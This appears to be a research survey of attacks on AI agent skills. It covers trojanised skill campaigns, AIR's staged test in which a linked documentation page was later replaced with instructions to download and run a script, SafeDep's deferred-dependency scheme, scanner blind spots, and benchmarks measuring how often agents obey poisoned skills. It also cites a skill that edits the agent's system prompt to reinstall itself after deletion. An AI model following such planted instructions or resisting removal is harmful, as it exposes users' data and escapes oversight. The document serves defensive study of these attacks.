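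The skills in TrojanPony, a campaign that Air Security described on 26 November, contained the malware themselves instead of loading it remotely. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that the attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July, with a Windows trojan in the package. In late November, one of them was still on skills.sh with three passing security audits, although the scanners had access to the harmful files. A clean scan therefore does not show that a malicious skill kept its payload elsewhere. Air Security also counted 487 repositories carrying the malware, of which 413 were copies that remained after the original account was gone.

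Even with TrojanPony, the attacker could choose part of the attack after the infection. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, a Chinese news report, says that the trojan could download further components for stealing passwords. It also says that the fake skills kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason for suspicion.

### What case reports can establish

The four cases below show that criminals use skills to load code and data they can replace. None of them documents the full sequence in which a skill's files stay the same while its remote content changes from harmless to harmful.

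| Case | Harmful from the start? | Did the skill's files change? | Did the remote content change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Yes | No change reported | Replaceable, but no change reported |
| TradingView assistants | Yes | No change reported | Replaceable, but no change reported |
| Money-radar | Referral links in place when Unit 42 examined it | No change reported | Replaceable, but no change reported |
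| Paperclip copies | No, the skills were clean until 11 July | Yes | Replaceable, but the same program in every captured response |

The missing sequence may reflect how investigators work more than what criminals do. An investigator normally checks what a skill's links return that day. If the page is still harmless, or its owner has restored the harmless version, the investigator won't classify the skill as malicious. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* notes that the harm can appear two or more stages after a benign-looking skill, so an investigator can also stop before reaching it.

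Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. In one group, apparently the Model Context Protocol servers it had flagged, 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw. This doesn't show that late switches are rare among skills, because the figure covers servers, and comparing versions of a skill can't detect a change in the remote content it loads. Ox reported that 67% of the servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where outsiders could not verify the code at all.

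The counts of malicious skills are no better as a measure of prevalence. Koi's 12% covers a single registry during a surge in malicious skills. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counted more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills or Model Context Protocol servers, in a wave that peaked in April. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports another count, by the security company Acronis. These totals include both skills that carried their malware and skills that fetched it. Some of the skills may not have been criminal, since ESET found a group that looked like laboratory tests.

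Nobody has a reliable count of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online in February, with a total of 14,285 downloads, but downloading a package doesn't mean that someone followed its instructions and installed the malware.

Most of the organisations that report these cases sell protection against them. Koi's report ends by introducing the company's own skill scanner. Unit 42 lists a Koi product among those that protect Palo Alto Networks customers, so the two shouldn't be treated as commercially independent sources. Zenity presented its findings alongside AI Total, a free service for testing skills, and The Next Web pointed out that the fix was also a sales pitch. These commercial interests are a good reason to distrust the largest numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened. Koi, Unit 42 and Zenity Labs published skill names and file hashes that other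 researchers can check. Vercel, GitHub and OpenClaw took down the skills that Unit 42 and Zenity Labs reported to them, although malware on their own platforms is embarrassing for them.

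## Staged tests with real registries and packages

In the spring of 2026, Air Security (AIR), which later described TrojanPony, ran a test in which it published a skill with nothing harmful in it, waited until people had installed it, and then replaced the page it loaded. The criminal cases lack this sequence. AIR published the results in June as *The Story of Skills*. In January, SafeDep had used a small sample skill to explain how an attacker could do much the same through a software package.

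### AIR's landing-page skill

With AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, an agent interviewed the user about a product and its brand, then designed a web page for it using Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that AIR aimed the skill at non-technical users, but the skill's text, in skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), is written for developers who know HTML but have never thought about branding. The skill seems to have been decent, as another catalogue, in Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, scored it 94% for following best practices.

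Stitch had to be set up first. AIR left the steps out of the skill and had the agent follow the documentation on an outside website. AIR owned the site, whose address resembled the name of Google's product. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. The skill required the agent to finish the setup before starting the interview, so a new user's agent would open the page early. The criminals behind ClawHavoc, who had no connection to AIR, had also presented their downloads as a prerequisite.

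AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and skills.sh first recorded it on 2 May. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried passed the skill, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones skills.sh uses.

Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with a version containing instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached. It counted roughly 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts. A criminal would have done more harm, but AIR did collect the addresses of people who thought they were installing a design tool.

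In the earlier notation, P stayed the same, R(0) was Google's documentation, and R(t) was whatever AIR put on the page. A signature on the skill would have stayed valid throughout because it would have covered only P.

### What the scanners examined

One of the scan results is public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit by one of the three companies that check skills for skills.sh, rated the skill safe on 2 May. The audit noted that the agent would install outside software for Stitch if the computer didn't already have it. It also correctly listed prompt injection as a risk, but the only source it identified was the user's own interview answers, such as the product pitch and brand adjectives, and users are unlikely to attack themselves. It didn't mention the documentation page.

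From the start, AIR's skill contained an address posing as Google's. A reviewer who looked up the owner of that address could have rejected the skill without predicting how the page would change. Opening the link wouldn't have helped much, because on that day it led to Google's real documentation. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, a reconstruction of the test, writes that the usual scanners "could not possibly catch the attack". They couldn't have caught the later page, but a scanner could have checked who owned the address. A reviewer would have no such clue if an honest skill linked to a real vendor's documentation and someone later hijacked that documentation.

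ClawHub's automatic review of a very similar skill, whose uploader may have had no connection to AIR, came closer to identifying the problem. It recommended that the author document exactly which commands the agent would run to install the Stitch software, and that users proceed without that information only if they trusted the source. The review could not predict what the installation would later involve, but it did identify that the package did not specify this.

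Scanning only the package is common practice, and vendors document it openly. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security (Preview)* describes a scanner that AIR is not known to have tested. The scanner analyses each uploaded package without running it and returns a verdict of Allowed or Blocked. Palo Alto Networks' *Troubleshoot AI Skill Security* adds that repeat scans of a skill with the same fingerprint are nearly instant, which suggests the product looks up its earlier verdict. If so, a skill shell would get the same verdict however much the linked page had changed. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes scans at upload time, though JFrog has a separate "suspicious" category for behavior that could be either malicious or legitimate, such as having the agent install an unverified skill from GitHub.

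Three weeks before AIR published, the security firm Trail of Bits had already bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a payload until the package passes. Those adjustments happen before the scan and the package then stays fixed, whereas AIR changed the content after the scan. The Hacker News nonetheless presents the Trail of Bits work as an earlier demonstration of the same thing.

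The scanners' agreement that AIR's skill was clean was also less reassuring than it looked, because none of them checked the external page. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the problems they flagged between them. The article attributes this to all of them ignoring external links, but that can't be the whole explanation, because scanners that ignore the same thing should agree about it, as they did about AIR's skill.

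### Borrowed stars and a merged submission

The repository's 36,000 stars were no evidence about AIR's skill, because people had given them to a collection of other skills, most or all before AIR's was added. But catalogues commonly show the repository's total beside each skill. A listing on Claude Marketplaces, *brand landingpage*, showed 36,200 stars in mid-May, and skills.sh showed 37,600 in July. A marketer looking at either page could reasonably have thought that tens of thousands of people liked this landing-page skill.

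*The Agentic Browser Attack Surface You Are Not Thinking About* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes a top-ranked skill, examined by Cisco's researchers, whose popularity someone had artificially inflated. AIR didn't need to fake popularity because it needed only one accepted submission, which required a skill worth including.

A maintainer's acceptance of a skill should count for more than stars, because the maintainer has at least had the chance to look at the files. But accepting a skill does not commit the maintainer to keep rereading every page it links to, and GitHub would not notify them when one of those pages changes, as it would if someone proposed an edit to the skill.

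The accepted skill also spread without further effort from AIR. The catalogue MCP Servers carried it in *brand-landingpage*, in addition to the listings on skills.sh, Tessl and Claude Marketplaces, and gave directions for installing it from the same repository. A cautious user who checked all four catalogues would have found listings for the same files.

### How well AIR's claims hold up

Hoppe followed the test through the pull request (the proposal to add the skill), the review and the file itself on GitHub, and noted which details come only from AIR. The Hacker News and The Next Web make a similar distinction, but their articles are so alike that they are best treated as one account.

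| Claim | Support from outside AIR |
|---|---|
| A large repository accepted the skill | The GitHub records that Hoppe followed, and the catalogue listings |
| Scanners passed it | Gen Agent Trust Hub's public audit; nothing comparable for Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners |
| Package scanners don't cover later changes to a linked page | The Hacker News, and other scanner makers' documentation |
| AIR replaced the page | None in GitHub's history, which doesn't record changes to other websites |
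| About 26,000 agents ran the script | A similar number of recorded installs, which is not the same thing |
| Some agents were on corporate accounts | None |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | None |

The number of agents is the most doubtful part. skills.sh showed 27,500 installs in July, and the Claude Marketplaces listing showed 25,400 on 17 May, only fifteen days after skills.sh first recorded the skill. AIR's figure of 26,000 lies between the two, but that doesn't necessarily confirm it.

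But an install doesn't show that an agent ran the script. If 26,000 agents really sent back an address, that would be about 95% of the installs recorded by July. Almost everyone who installed the skill would have had to use it after AIR changed the page, with an agent that followed the page's instructions. Yet according to Gen's audit, the agent was supposed to install the Stitch software only if it was missing, so it would have had little reason to return to the page if the user had already completed the setup with Google's real documentation.

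The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, because the skills.sh counter misses users who don't share their data and people who installed the skill some other way. The true number of installations could have been much higher. "Reached" may also have meant little more than "installed". Other accounts have already changed the wording. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control*, a commentary from a company that sells access controls for agents, describes more than 26,000 agents as "affected".

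AIR presumably identified the corporate accounts from the email addresses, but an address at a company's domain doesn't show what the agent could reach on that company's systems. The claim of full control goes further than the test showed, because AIR's script only sent an email address. An agent that downloads and runs a stranger's script has given the stranger a foothold, but how much the stranger can do with it depends on the actions open to the agent in that session.

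AIR's report ended with a pitch for a managed marketplace of skills that the company was about to launch. On 1 September, AIR (2026) announced $50 million in funding, led by the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks, for a "firewall" that checks what enters an agent's context and a marketplace of vetted add-ons. The trade press covered the launch two days later (Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* praises the founders for finding a hole, proving it, publishing it and then shipping "the thing that closes it". This is a normal way to start a security company and doesn't make the test false, but nobody involved had a reason to choose the smaller of two possible numbers.

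The Hacker News and The Next Web report no reply from the repository's maintainers, Vercel or the scanners' makers. The skill was still on skills.sh in early July, two weeks after The Next Web's article, and in late July Tessl still displayed a pass from Snyk with no findings. The pass may have been correct by then, if AIR had restored the page or someone had removed the link. Hoppe subtitled his 23 September article "An Attack That Is Still Live".

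### SafeDep's deferred dependency

SafeDep built a sample skill that formats code. Its SKILL.md has the agent run a short Python script on the file the user wants formatted. A comment at the top of the script names one outside package, with no version number, and the rest of the script passes the file to that package.

The tool that runs the script fetches the newest version of that package from PyPI into a temporary environment. On the first run, the package works as intended and the user gets a formatted file.

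In SafeDep's scenario, the attacker controls both the skill and the package. Some weeks later, the attacker publishes a new, malicious version of the package. The skill's files remain the same, including the comment that names the package, but the next time the tool looks for the newest version, it finds the malicious one. SafeDep expects this to affect every new run of the skill. Computers that reuse a saved copy of the older version may get the malicious one later.

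SafeDep contrasts this with traditional software package attacks, where the malicious code has to exist when the user installs the package. An ordinary program usually keeps the versions it was installed with until the next update. With SafeDep's script, each run can be a fresh installation, though the user may think of it only as formatting a file.

SafeDep's demonstration is more modest than AIR's. It shows how the pieces fit together and explains what a malicious release would do, but it doesn't report publishing one or reaching any users. The mechanism is still less in doubt than AIR's count, because the tool is designed to download the newest version.

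### How the two tests differ

| | AIR's landing-page skill | SafeDep's formatting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Instructions on a web page | Deferred dependency |
| What changes | The text of the page | The newest version of the package |
| What the model sees | The new instructions, including the request to download and run a script | Usually only the script's output |
| Simplest remedy | Put the setup instructions in the skill | Name one exact version of the package |

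AIR's attack depended on persuading the model. The new text entered the context window, where the model could have detected that a documentation page now told it to run an unfamiliar script. A product that asks the user before running a command would also have let the user object, though a marketer who had just been told that Stitch needed setting up would probably have said yes. In SafeDep's case, the model decides only whether to run the formatter, which it has good reason to do.

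The package channel gives defenders an advantage because other people are watching it. PyPI is a public registry, each release has a version number and a date, and a publisher can't upload a different file under a filename already in use. Security companies scan new releases, which is presumably how defenders caught the Paperclip attacker's two packages so quickly. AIR, by contrast, could change its own web page without leaving any public record.

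Both remedies are simple but incomplete. If AIR had been required to put the setup steps in the skill, a reviewer could have read the steps the agent would follow. Those steps would still have involved installing software, which would also need to be pinned to an exact version. Pinning the version in SafeDep's skill keeps out the later release, but gives no protection if the pinned version is already malicious. SafeDep also recommends reviewing the package by hand, running scripts in a sandbox and limiting the agent's network access. An attacker who writes the skill won't pin the version voluntarily, so pinning works only if a registry or the user's organisation requires it.

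### What the tests leave unmeasured

AIR's test is good evidence that the attack is feasible under real conditions. Maintainers who didn't know about the test accepted the skill, public catalogues spread it, and a working scanner passed it. Even if AIR's count was many times too high, thousands of people had installed a skill whose setup page belonged to someone they didn't know.

A single success can't show how often criminals do this or how often they would succeed. Neither press account mentions whether other repositories turned AIR down. AIR later surveyed 142,836 skills, which is a better way to find out how many depend on outside content, but the survey can't show how many of their owners intend harm.

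AIR published the number of agents that sent back an address but not the number that opened the changed page, so the test doesn't show how readily agents obey such a page. AIR controlled the website and could have counted both. If 30,000 agents had opened the page and 26,000 had complied, the rate of obedience would be alarming. The finding would be different if the same agents had opened it ten times each, or if most had refused.

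It is also unclear how the agents would have responded to a more harmful request. A model that installs design software because a setup page tells it to might well refuse a plain instruction to send someone the user's private keys. But an attacker who puts the theft inside the script can use exactly the same request as AIR did. AIR's result is therefore better evidence about malicious scripts than about openly malicious instructions.

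## Surveys of how many skills depend on outside content

After its test, AIR surveyed 142,836 skills and reported that 17,822 of them (12.5%) referred the agent to an outside source of instructions that AIR judged untrusted. Those skills had 6.7 million installations in total. PromptArmor, another security company, found that a much larger share, 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills, mentioned an outside package or web address. Both companies counted skills that refer to outside content, not attacks, and AIR counted only those it considered risky.

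Other surveys looked for security flaws in general, or for malware. Snyk (2026) scanned skills from ClawHub and skills.sh for its ToxicSkills study. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran suspicious skills in isolated containers and watched what they did (*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). Liu and others had earlier searched for 14 kinds of vulnerability, in a paper that Li and colleagues summarise. Firmis Labs, a small security company, published another scan in its *State of AI Agent Security* (2026).

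| Survey | Skills | Date | Uses content that can change | Judged risky | Confirmed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1,046,413 | Not given | 52.1% | Not counted | Not counted |
| AIR | 142,836 | 2026 | Not counted separately | 12.5% | Not counted |
| Snyk | 3,984 | To 5 February 2026 | 17.7% fetch third-party content | 13.4% have a critical issue | 76 (1.9%) |
| Earlier Liu paper, per Li and colleagues | 42,447 | Published January 2026 | Not counted separately | 26.1% | Not counted |
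| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | January 2026 | Not counted separately | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| Firmis Labs | 40,059 | Published April 2026 | 5% fetch untrusted content | 17.3% have a flaw | 14 (0.03%) |

### What PromptArmor and AIR counted

PromptArmor doesn't explain how it detected outside content, but its categories suggest that it counted almost any link. Of the 522,456 skills with a web address, 305,044 pointed to code-hosting sites such as GitHub and 82,084 to documentation or reference pages. A link that only credits the author would presumably count the same as one the agent has to follow on every run.

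Some of the addresses don't lead to outside content. PromptArmor found placeholder addresses, like those used in examples, in 65,269 skills, and local or numeric addresses in 12,206. The categories overlap, so these counts can't simply be subtracted from the total. But even if none of those skills had any other outside content, the share of skills counted would fall only from 52.1% to 44.7%. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many skills mention outside content, but how many of them actually send the agent to it is much less certain.

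PromptArmor found packages in a smaller group of 133,074 skills, or 12.7%, most of which also contained a web address. The closeness to AIR's 12.5% is a coincidence. PromptArmor doesn't report how many of these skills fix the package's version, so anywhere from very few to nearly all of them could have deferred dependencies.

AIR used a narrower definition than PromptArmor, counting a skill only if its outside source supplied instructions and AIR distrusted that source. Vercel's design skill, which loads Vercel's own rules, would count for PromptArmor but presumably not for AIR. AIR's figure therefore comes closer to measuring the danger its own test had shown, but it depends on the judgment of a company that sells vetted skills. A familiar host doesn't guarantee safety, since PromptArmor found skills that retrieved malicious payloads from public GitHub repositories.

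Snyk's scanner applied two definitions to the same skills on ClawHub and got very different results. It found that 17.7% fetched third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts, but only 2.9% fell into a stricter category, which *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's technical report, describes as outside addresses and dependencies that "could control agent behavior at runtime". The 2.9% and AIR's 12.5% are better starting points for estimating how many skills could behave like AIR's. The 52.1% is better for estimating how many skills a company would have to review before approving them.

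The samples differ too. About 905,000 of the 1.95 million skills that PromptArmor gathered came from one marketplace, SkillsMP. Only 8,078 came from ClawHub, which holds over 70,000 according to HiddenLayer, another security company. PromptArmor then merged identical skills, which removed about 46% of the total. Merging is sensible for describing the variety of skills on offer, but it counts a skill that people have copied a thousand times only once.

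AIR's count of 6.7 million installations is a better indication of reach, though it has the usual problems of install counters. The average is about 376 per skill, but few skills are probably close to it, since a handful as popular as Vercel's design skill could account for much of the total.

CraftedSignal (2026), a site that summarises security news, reports a study that found 121 skills depending on seven GitHub repositories whose owners had changed their account names. Anyone could claim the abandoned names and recreate the repositories, which would replace the skills for people who downloaded them afterwards. This isn't quite the skill-shell problem, in which the skill itself stays unchanged. But the study counts only skills that a stranger could take over now, rather than every skill whose content could conceivably change.

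### From flaws to confirmed malware

The earlier Liu paper's 26.1% figure covers prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply chain risks. According to Liu and colleagues, that study couldn't distinguish malice from developers' mistakes or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran. Most figures of this kind have the same limitations. Unit 42 compared skills' descriptions with their behavior across a whole registry and found that most skills deviated, but it attributed the vast majority of the deviations to sloppy documentation. Airia's *Skills are the new supply chain. The marketplace is not ready* (2026) reports that 10.7% of 46,316 skills failed its test. The test checked where a skill's code sends data, not what remote content it loads, and the failures include skills whose authors had accidentally published their own passwords.

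The choice of scanner affects the results even more. In the study that CraftedSignal reports, scanners examined 238,180 skills and failed between 3.79% (about 9,000) and 41.93% (about 100,000) of them.

Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%). It calls these "malicious payloads" in its headline but confirms only 76 in the text. Snyk also warns anyone who installed a skill in the past month of a 13% chance that it has a critical flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random. The three detectors that Snyk rates critical found nothing in 100 leading skills from skills.sh. This undermines the 13% figure, but it isn't strong evidence that the popular skills were safe, because Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on such skills.

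Liu and colleagues did the most work to separate malicious skills from risky ones. They began with 98,380 skills from two registries and searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each one in a container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate security-related tools, such as password managers. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of being notified.

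Liu and colleagues labeled 118 of the 157 malicious skills as downloading and running a remote script. But one actor had published 85 of the 157 from a template, and at least 83 of those 85 ran a remote script. Among the other 72 skills, the share was a little under half, which is probably a better guide to how common the technique was among attackers.

Snyk's equivalent figure could be 21% or 100%, depending on what is counted. Of the malicious skills it confirmed, 21% fetched content at run time that could control the agent, while 100% triggered its detector for suspicious downloads, which also covers "prerequisite" programs like those in ClawHavoc. In both cases, the payload is outside the package.

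Snyk's 1.9% is twelve times Liu and colleagues' 0.16%, though the studies were weeks apart. Snyk collected its skills partly from ClawHub during the surge that included ClawHavoc, and it counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name. Liu and colleagues used other registries and crawled them in January, mostly before the surge. They also required evidence of harmful behavior in the container.

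They call their count of 157 a lower bound. When they rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in the whole group. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If one in ten of such candidates was malicious, the true total would be more than three times as high. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, which might well have included a skill like AIR's.

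Snyk's percentages also allow a rough estimate of how often a skill that loads outside content is malicious. If they apply to all 3,984 skills, about 116 skills fell into the strict category, and about 16 of those (roughly one in seven) were among the 76 known to be malicious. In the broader category of skills that fetch third-party content, about 41 of 705 were known to be malicious, or one in seventeen. These figures come from an unusually bad period on ClawHub, and Snyk's reviewers checked only hundreds of skills by hand, so they may have missed some malicious ones.

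### An invented example of false alarms

When few of the skills that load outside content are harmful, most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 such skills are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
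| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or 4.5%. In general, if h is the share of skills that are harmful, s the share of harmful skills that the detector catches, and w the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)w)

If 10% of the skills were harmful instead of 0.1%, 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At 0.1%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless skills for half of its alarms to be correct.

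Liu and colleagues' pattern search flagged 4,287 skills, of which they confirmed 157 (3.7%) as malicious. They report a precision of 99.6% for their full method, which includes running the skills, meaning that nearly all the skills it identifies as malicious are malicious. But they measured this on 300 skills, half of them malicious, whereas they could confirm only about one in 600 in the registries. The 157 confirmed cases are more trustworthy than this measurement alone would indicate, because two people reviewed each one.

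Snyk's record of no false alarms among 100 leading skills is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills, like the one in the example, would still raise no false alarms in a test of 100 harmless skills about 13% of the time.

A registry could have people check 2,093 skills to find 95 harmful ones, but a user who gets 21 false alarms for every real one probably won't check any. The example also makes the detector look better than it is, because "harmful" here means harmful on the day of the scan. A skill whose page will turn malicious next month counts as harmless today, so missing it isn't counted as an error.

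### What a repeated crawl could find

These surveys describe skills as they were when collected or run, so none could detect a page that someone replaced afterwards, as AIR did.

*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) comes closest to measuring change over time. It counted the versions of software engineering skills on ClawHub and found 969 skills with a single version, while the most frequently updated skill had 72. Some of the long histories were repeated releases with no real changes. The 969 could also include skills that load a remote page whose content is replaced every week.

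To find replacements, researchers would have to check the outside content repeatedly. They could draw a random sample of skills from several registries, add extra popular ones, and list every address and package each skill uses, including those that appear only when it runs. They would then fetch everything at least daily for several months, each time saving a copy and recording the date, any redirection to another site and the domain's current owner. They would also have to make some requests through a real agent, because a server can send different pages to a researcher's crawler and a user's agent.

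Most changes would be harmless, since people often correct documentation and release new versions. The researchers would have to sort the changes, first by checking whether the new text changes the agent's instructions, and then by running the skill in a sandbox with the old content and again with the new. They could report three rates: how often linked content changes, how often the change affects what the agent does, and how often it causes harm. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

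The sample would have to be large. If one linked skill in 10,000 turned harmful each year, a year-long study of 10,000 skills would find one case on average and would have about a 37% chance of finding none. Finding no cases among 30,000 skills would be reasonable evidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, provided that the crawler visited while the harmful content was up and could recognise it. A crawler that visited once a day would have about a one in twelve chance of catching a page that was malicious for only two hours.

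Packages would be easier to study than web pages, because researchers could check the registries' release records to see whether any package that a skill names without a version later had a malicious release. For web pages, they would depend on the copies that the Internet Archive saved.

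## Laboratory experiments on agents and detectors

AIR counted the agents that ran its script but didn't report how many declined, and nobody outside AIR could repeat the test. In a laboratory, researchers know which skills are harmful, can give the same task to several agents, and can count refusals and false alarms as well as successes. However, laboratory experiments are less realistic. Most of those published in 2026 use packages that contain everything the attack needs, so they leave out the remote content that made AIR's test work.

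### Harm that waits for a later session

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of poisoned skill. A fixed skill has harmful content in its package at installation and never changes. A self-changing skill does no visible harm in its first session but alters its own stored files, and causes harm when the agent uses it for a later task.

The benchmark contains 687 fixed attacks and 192 self-changing ones across 71 skills. The tasks are mostly coding and data processing, and the harms include stealing data, falsifying a report and deleting files unrelated to the task. For a self-changing attack, the researchers ran one task, carried the altered skill folder into the environment for another task, and ran that task. A program, rather than a language model, then checked whether the harm had happened, for example by looking for a particular file.

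| Agent and model | Fixed: attack succeeded | Fixed: agent refused | Self-changing: attack succeeded | Self-changing: agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 25.3% | 51.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 37.8% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 0.6% | 45.8% | 0.5% |
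| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 5.8% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 0.0% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have found no harm from any of the 192 self-changing attacks. The user might not have noticed anything wrong after the later session either. The agent still completed the user's task in 38% of successful self-changing attacks on average, and poisoned skills hardly changed most models' task completion rates. Zenity has found a published skill that could also outlast a session. It contained instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

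Opus 4.7's attack success rate of 9.4% may overstate its resistance, because an attack also fails when the agent never opens the poisoned file. When Opus did engage with the file, the attack succeeded 41.5% of the time. The ratio of the two rates suggests that it engaged with the file in fewer than a quarter of the runs. An agent that used its skills more thoroughly could therefore be less safe.

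Ning and colleagues also report that agents refuse less often when the preparation and the harm fall in different sessions, because neither step looks malicious alone. Sonnet 4.6's results fit this explanation well. It engaged with the file in roughly 84% of fixed attacks and 74% of self-changing ones, yet its refusals almost disappeared in the self-changing attacks. Opus's results fit less well, because its engagement fell along with its refusals. If it refused only after engaging, the same rough arithmetic suggests that it refused more than half of the attacks it engaged with in both settings. The two sets of attacks also weren't matched, since all the self-changing ones come from just 12 pairs of tasks.

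A self-changing skill resembles a skill shell in its timing, but the change happens in the skill's own files, where a content hash would detect it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes requiring a skill that changes during use to pass verification again before the next session. This rule should stop the self-changing attacks in this benchmark, but it wouldn't protect against a replaced web page. The benchmark can't test that case because it excludes attackers who can adapt the payload after installation, and its containers couldn't access outside networks.

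Attacks that used scripts often succeeded because agents ran the scripts without reading them. This finding probably applies to remote payloads too, since an agent that doesn't read a script in its own folder is unlikely to read a package that the script downloads.

### Treating every update as a new skill

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) studied harmful updates to skills that had already been approved. They tested updates that requested more permissions, added malicious instructions, substituted a more powerful tool, introduced a compromised dependency, or came from someone impersonating the publisher.

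The baseline accepts every update to a skill once the original version is trusted, so it accepted all the malicious ones. This result is unsurprising because the baseline doesn't check updates, but products that update skills automatically behave the same way.

The defense checks each update as if it were a new skill. It verifies who published the update and restricts which packages the update may import. It also compares the new instructions with the old ones by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating the distance between them. The defense caught 92.5% of the malicious updates but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones.

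That false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 updates were malicious. The defense would catch about 93 of them and raise 3,663 false alarms, or about 40 for every malicious update caught. It makes these errors because it measures how much the text changes. A developer can change the text a lot by harmlessly reorganising the instructions, and an attacker may need to add only a sentence.

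The rates also depend heavily on simulated data. Badhe and Tiwari started from 327 real skills in a public catalogue, but they generated the attacks themselves. They don't say whether the harmless updates came from real version histories or how many updates they tested, so 92.5% could mean 37 out of 40 or 370 out of 400. Their experimental design lists a partly different set of attacks from their results, including abandoned maintainers and a return to an older version. The skills in their model have signatures and permission lists, which real skills mostly lack. The experiment is therefore better evidence that strict update checks annoy honest developers than of how well such checks would work on ClawHub.

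The defense runs when a publisher submits a new version, so it would never start for a skill shell. AIR submitted nothing when it replaced its page. The compromised dependencies in the experiment arrive as part of an update, unlike the deferred dependency in SafeDep's example. Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that studying how dependencies change would require long histories that they didn't have.

### Reading the files or running the skill

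A detector can examine a skill's files or run the skill in isolation and observe the effects. The largest comparison of file-reading detectors is *MalSkillBench*, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and researchers had checked them by hand. Another 3,214 were artificial, each included only after an agent ran it in a sandbox and monitoring found evidence of the intended behavior. The remaining 27 came from detectors' own test suites.

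| Detector | How it works | Tested on | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Reads files, with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Reads files, with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Reads files, with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 86.6% | 15.5% |
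| Snyk Agent Scan | Reads files | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Reads files, with many antivirus engines | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillDetonate | Runs the skill | A benchmark of artificial attacks | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| SkillDetonate | Runs the skill | 622 real malicious skills | 87.3% | Not tested |
| AI Total (Zenity) | Runs the skill | Not published | Not published | Not published |

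The scanners that use language models catch most attacks but flag many harmless skills, because installing a program or asking for an access key can be either an attack or an ordinary step. VirusTotal almost never flags a harmless skill, but the comparison favors it because the 4,000 harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's security screening, in which VirusTotal takes part.

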